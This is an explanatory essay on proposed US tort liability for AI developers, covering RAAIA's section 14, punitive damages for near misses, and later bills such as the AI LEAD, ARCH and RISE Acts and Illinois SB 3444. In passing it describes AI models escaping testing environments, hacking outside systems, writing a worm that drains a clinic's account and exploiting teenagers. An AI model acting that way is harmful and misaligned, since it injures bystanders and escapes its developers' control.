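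Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay before a catastrophe happens, when a smaller accident shows that they were risking one. Suppose a model escapes during testing and does $10 million of damage, and experts estimate that one such escape in a thousand would cause $1 trillion of harm. If the developer and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion, $980 billion of that harm would go uncompensated. The developer would therefore owe a thousandth of that amount, $980 million, in punitive damages on top of the $10 million.

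Existing law would not allow this award, which is 98 times the compensatory damages. The Supreme Court has said that the limit is normally a single-digit multiple. If the developer had been careful, most states would allow no punitive damages at all. Congress could change that rule by statute. It might also make the high multiple easier to defend by writing a formula into the act, since the Court objects partly to awards that defendants could not have foreseen, but a constitutional challenge would be certain. Estimating the odds would be just as much of a problem. If they were one in ten thousand, the punitive award would fall to $98 million, and no one can confidently choose between the two estimates.

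Weil would allow the damages only where the cheapest further precautions against the small accident would also reduce the risk of the large one. Otherwise a company could save money by preventing embarrassing minor incidents without reducing the more serious risk. The Hugging Face breach probably meets this condition, because a more secure test environment would also help contain a more dangerous model. A chatbot libeling someone probably does not, because a filter for names would fix that problem without helping to prevent a catastrophe.

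RAAIA's punitive damages probably could not do this job. Courts would have to be able to award them without proof of recklessness, and the harm threshold would have to be low, because near misses by definition do limited damage. A bill that applied only to harm above $500 million would exclude nearly all of them. Weil also concedes that the method deters only catastrophes that tend to be preceded by smaller, more likely accidents. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous harm, courts would have no earlier case to decide.

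## Criticism of the bill and the liability bills that followed

Most critics of RAAIA in April 2024 attacked its permits and the powers of its new agency. Mowshowitz, one of the few people to comment on section 14, supported civil liability in principle but thought the price was "set maximally high, at least within the range of sanity". Though not a legal expert, Mowshowitz sensed that the section probably went too far, as model bills tend to, and that compromise would be wise. Mowshowitz did not say which liability rules should be relaxed.

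### Attacks on the rest of the bill

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that requires people to get the government's permission before they speak, and courts treat such rules much more harshly than penalties imposed afterwards. Mowshowitz replied that Cato objects this way to nearly every bill, and that he wished critics would say how likely a court was to strike a law down. His reply doesn't answer the legal objection, but that objection applies only to the bill's permits. Section 14 would require no permission and would take effect only after someone had been hurt. Damages for what a chatbot writes raise a different free-speech question, which the Florida State University suit may help to answer.

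Matt Mittelsteadt objected to the bill's severability clause, which governs what happens to the rest of the statute if a court strikes part of it down. Under the clause, a court that found a provision unconstitutional should amend it to reduce major security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Mittelsteadt read this as almost a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply, which is an exaggeration, because the clause expressly keeps courts within constitutional limits. Mowshowitz thought the clause was good law if courts could legally do this, but federal judges usually refuse to rewrite statutes and leave that to Congress. Section 14 would depend very little on the clause, because its most vulnerable part is punitive damages, and judges already reduce excessive awards without striking down the law behind them.

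Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called RAAIA "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career, pointing to the agency's rulemaking powers. Congress can disapprove a federal agency's rule, and the agency then may not reissue it in substantially the same form. Under RAAIA, a rule would count as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress rejected a rule requiring $10 billion of liability insurance, the agency could issue one requiring $8 billion. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson's criticism of this provision and would have deleted it. He was less worried about the power to bring urgent rules into force without the usual waiting period, which Chilson also criticized, because Congress could still overturn the rule afterwards.

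Jeremiah Johnson dismissed the whole bill as incompetent and likely to set back regulation. Mowshowitz tested this by showing the text to an acquaintance who had done political work outside AI. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and "a very good v1" but would have used an existing agency. One anonymous reader's opinion is weak evidence against the charge of incompetence. Another reader, Jules Robins, thought some of the penalties were too light.

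A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay on the forum LessWrong made a more careful criticism. The commenter counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal legislation and argued that each could fail. Introducing so many at once also makes it hard to learn from the result, just as a beginner who invents a whole recipe learns less than a cook who changes one ingredient. This criticism seems right about the rulemaking provisions. It is less persuasive about section 14, because courts have long experience with strict liability, joint and several liability, punitive damages and private suits. However, the bar on arguing that misalignment was unforeseeable is new, and so is the combination of all these rules in one federal statute on AI. Another commenter defended CAIP's approach, arguing that a complete bill would be ready if a disaster suddenly created the political will to pass it.

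### No sponsor and a narrower second draft

According to Green-Lowe, CAIP had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill and four staff briefings by the time it released RAAIA without a sponsor. No member of Congress is known to have introduced the bill since.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) released a revised bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA), on 29 April 2025. It would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who build narrow AI with limited uses. Independent auditors would have to confirm a system's safeguards before the government issued a deployment permit. CAIP's announcement describes the liability rules only as "articulating a standard of care" and setting clear frameworks for damages.

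"Standard of care" is a term from negligence law, so CAIP may have retreated from strict liability. The phrase alone doesn't prove this, because RAAIA also combined a duty of care with strict liability. If RAIA did rely on negligence, a developer would present its auditor's approval in court as evidence of reasonable care, and a victim would search the audit report for warnings that the developer had ignored.

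The exemption is a clearer concession because it would spare small companies, which addresses much of the worry about applying section 14 to every AI developer. But training cost is a poor measure of a model's danger. If the exemption covers liability, a company that spent $900 million would face only ordinary tort law, whatever its model did. As training methods improve, developers can also build equally capable models for less, so the exemption would cover increasingly dangerous models unless Congress lowered the cost threshold.

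In mid-2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) acknowledged that RAIA was ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing, but called it roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. CAIP offered to help congressional offices split off a small part of the bill and did not mind whether they credited CAIP, which makes the bill's influence hard to trace. Similar liability rules in later bills are weak evidence of that influence, because Arnold and the Future of Life Institute were recommending some of them at about the same time. No public evidence shows that the sponsors of any later bill borrowed from section 14.

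### Later bills that would make developers pay

Two later texts most closely resemble section 14. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The other is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, the model bill for state legislatures discussed earlier for its rules on contracts and contribution.

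| | RAAIA, section 14 | AI LEAD Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Strict liability, except for bona fide error | Negligence, or strict liability for a defective product | Strict liability |
| **Minimum harm** | None in Mowshowitz's outline | None | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| **Several defendants** | Joint and several liability | Ambiguous, but a deployer can answer for a developer that cannot pay | Joint and several liability among frontier developers |
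| **Contracts** | No rule in Mowshowitz's outline | No waivers or unreasonable limits on liability | No waivers, forced arbitration or indemnities from other companies |
| **Who may sue** | Injured parties and the government | Individuals, classes, and federal and state attorneys general | Injured parties, classes and the state attorney general |
| **Status** | No known sponsor | In a Senate committee | Template for states |

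The AI LEAD Act grew out of concern about chatbots' effects on children. Its findings mention teenagers who died after being exploited by a chatbot, and in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, the sponsors present it as part of a bipartisan effort to protect children online. The bill would nevertheless cover almost any AI system and almost any injury, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. A court could not reject a claim by the clinic whose bank account a worm had drained simply because the clinic's loss was purely financial.

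The clinic would have more to prove under the AI LEAD Act than under section 14. The act would make a developer strictly liable, even if it had taken "all possible care", but only for harm from a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way. The clinic could argue that asking a model for a worm is foreseeable misuse by criminals, but it would still have to show that the model was defective.

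That could be difficult, because a person alleging a defective design must generally identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The drafting leaves some doubt about whether this requirement covers strict liability claims, because it refers to the subsection on careless design but calls the product "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase from the subsection on strict liability. If courts applied the requirement to both kinds of claim, a victim would lose whenever nobody knew of a safer design. Section 14 is much tougher on this point because it bars the argument that misalignment was unforeseeable.

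The act contains something like the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan recommends. A jury could infer a defect if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes did not wholly explain it. A model's escape from a test would probably qualify.

The enforcement section lets individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue, but doesn't mention companies. The omission is probably a mistake, because the findings mention harm to businesses and the act defines a claimant as any "person", including a corporation. But a court that followed the enforcement section literally would dismiss a suit by an incorporated clinic or by Hugging Face. Section 14, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, has no such restriction.

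The rule on shared blame is also confusing. A developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The quoted words seem to cancel "jointly and severally". Another provision would achieve most of the effect of joint and several liability. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, and may then try to recover the money from the developer. In the earlier example of a $10 billion loss, the rich deployer might have to cover nearly all of it. If the developer is in court and can pay, an innocent deployer can get the case against it dismissed. This is fairer to deployers than ordinary joint and several liability, and victims lose little.

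A developer could not make a deployer give up this right of recovery, because the act forbids contracts that waive "any right" connected with such harm, though it does not expressly forbid indemnities. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. This partly addresses another complaint about RAAIA, that its drafters wrote as if America were the only country building AI. However, having an agent does not guarantee that anyone can collect a judgment from a company abroad.

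### The catastrophe bill

The ARCH Act is much stricter but applies to far fewer cases. It declares the development of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Without that declaration, courts would probably decide the question against victims. The Act covers developers whose training runs exceed a suggested threshold of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which RAAIA's medium tier begins.

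The Future of Life Institute would add up harm over twelve months, so its harm threshold is easier to reach than it appears from the headline figures. If one developer's chatbots contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year, the deaths would count together, as would the damage one computer worm did to 10,000 clinics. The threshold for critical infrastructure has no dollar figure, so victims of an attack that shut down a region's power might qualify even if the attack destroyed little property.

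The bill makes companies that publish their model weights liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version for five years after release. The general rule for frontier developers is not limited to foreseeable harm or to five years. If courts treated the specific rule as replacing the general one, a company could reduce its liability by publishing a model. Section 14 avoids this by ruling out open source as a defense.

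A small company that removed the safeguards from a published model would usually owe nothing under the ARCH Act, because it would not be a frontier developer, though victims could still sue it for negligence. The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a companion bill for more ordinary cases, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would classify frontier models as products and authorize joint and several liability across the whole AI supply chain. Under the two bills together, only disasters would trigger strict liability without proof of a defect.

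### Bills that would shield developers

Other legislators have tried to reduce developers' liability in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate that June. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors a model makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, testing and limits, along with the instructions that shape its behavior, and keep both up to date. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the protection.

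If a diagnostic model missed a tumor and the doctor relied on it, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice but not a developer that had met the conditions, even if the developer had been careless. If the doctor had acted reasonably in trusting the model, the patient might recover nothing. The disclosures would be valuable, since developers often keep such instructions private, but in exchange the patient would lose the right to sue the developer. The act would override state law on these claims. It would not affect the clinic, because the stranger who asked for the worm was not a professional serving a client.

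Illinois considered a liability shield for much larger accidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) uses nearly the same thresholds as the ARCH Act (100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage), but to the opposite effect. A developer would not be liable for harm on that scale from weapons of mass destruction, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each model's risks. OpenAI supported the bill, and critics called it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

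The critics have a strong case. Suppose a careless developer's model escapes and, acting by itself, commits what would be a crime for a human. The developer could owe the full amount under negligence law if the model destroys $900 million of property, but would owe nothing if it destroys $1 billion. The developer would write the protocol that qualifies it for this shield, and the bill sets no minimum for how safe the protocol has to be. Read literally, the bill requires the developer to follow the protocol only until the model's release. A shield might be defensible if an outside body had approved the precautions, but a developer could also qualify by agreeing to give a federal agency access for testing, whatever the tests found.

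SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Legislators passed a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The act requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 but creates no private right of action, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Victims in Illinois must still rely on ordinary tort law, though the audits may give them better evidence.

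The RISE Act has also stalled. By spring 2026, it had no cosponsors and no recorded action beyond its introduction, according to FYI's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*.

### Liability in Congress after the 2026 hacking incidents

PolicyRisk lists Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, as cosponsors of the AI LEAD Act since March 2026. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* records no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it.

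After AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, Hawley proposed a narrower bill. It would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley also wanted to make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the legislation.

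Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, because a victim normally has to show that the company knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. If the bill leaves existing tort law alone, it would add little for a victim who can already sue for negligence. If it replaced negligence, it would shield developers, much like SB 3444. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Roll Call reports that Ohm also thought existing tort law was flexible enough to cover AI, but warned that hacking prosecutions could fail because the law requires proof of intent, a test written for human defendants. Several Republicans on the committee were more concerned about falling behind China.

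Other senators were negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that includes a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft is closer to RAAIA's overall design than the AI LEAD Act is. It would also override state AI laws, which could prevent any state from enforcing the ARCH Act, depending on the draft's wording. The AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections.

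A House Democrat has separately proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats, who won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, plan legislation on independent testing and consumer protection and may also clarify when AI companies are liable, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. They have not yet named a bill. The AI LEAD Act, the RISE Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill will all lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them.
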